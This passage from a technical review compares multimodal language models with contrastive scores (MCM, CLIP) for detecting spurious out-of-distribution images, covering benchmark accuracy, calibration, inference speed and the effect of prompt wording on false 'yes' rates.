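The ten models tested, mostly from 2024, did much worse on the hard cases. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 65.1% and InternVL2.5-8B's from 91.7% to 58.5%, where random guessing would score 50%. Some decline is expected, because the benchmark selects cases that contrastive models find difficult, and some of the tested models use the image encoder from CLIP, which is a contrastive model. For models whose training data is undisclosed, Lin and colleagues also cite the drop in accuracy as evidence that the images are OOD, so it is circular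 to treat the same drop as a finding about OOD images.

For anomaly detection, the user can avoid the problem by defining OOD relative to a list of known classes. A boat is OOD for a bird detector even if the model was trained on millions of boat images. That training may even help, because the model can then name the boat.

### Compared with contrastive scores

**Thresholds and calibration.** A user can set MCM's threshold to accept a chosen share of birds, while a yes-or-no answer fixes that share. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 67.6% of COCO objects without their cue, and a user can't raise this with a threshold unless the answer probabilities are available. SpurLens, SpuriVerse and OODBench evaluate answers rather than probabilities, so they don't test whether answers given with 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Contrastive scores aren't calibrated in this sense. At a temperature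 of 1, MCM gives even a clear duck a score of about 51%.

Asking a multimodal language model about each class separately is slow. In an OODBench experiment, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 9,988 questions in about 22 minutes on one graphics card, or 0.13 seconds each, while GPT-4o took about 4.6 seconds each. At Qwen2-VL's speed, asking about 100 classes would take 13 seconds per image, whereas Liu and colleagues timed MCM at 89 images per second. MM-OOD avoids most of this delay because it queries the language model only once, before any test image arrives.

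**Wording.** Contrastive scores depend on the prompt too, but the effect on language models can be large. Hosseini and colleagues tried several prompts on Spurious ImageNet, whose pictures show a cue without its object. These are the rates of false "yes" answers:

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Describe all objects and beware of misleading backgrounds | 16.4% | 15.1% | 24.6% |
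| Describe the image first, then answer the question | 4.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Plain question with a warning about the strongest cue | 4.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The general warning made all three models perform worse. Describing the image first helped, but in a separate test it lowered recognition of objects without their cue from 91.9% to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 72.0% for LLaVA. A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. On OODBench, asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's accuracy on hard cases from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.0% to 78.1%.

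None of the studies above compares a multimodal language model with a contrastive score on the same spurious-OOD test, though another study may have. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) has some of what such a comparison would need. It uses yes-or-no questions about constructed images that show only the background, and its models include LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and CLIP. Its main purpose is to make models unlearn the correlation by lowering the probability of the spurious answer while preserving correct ones.

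The separate results on Waterbirds can't replace a direct comparison. CLIP's FPR95 of 5.87% was measured on scenes without a bird, at a threshold that accepts 95% of birds. The language models' false "yes" rates of 23% to 61% were measured on landbirds on water, and the share of waterbirds they accepted depended on the question rather than on a set threshold.
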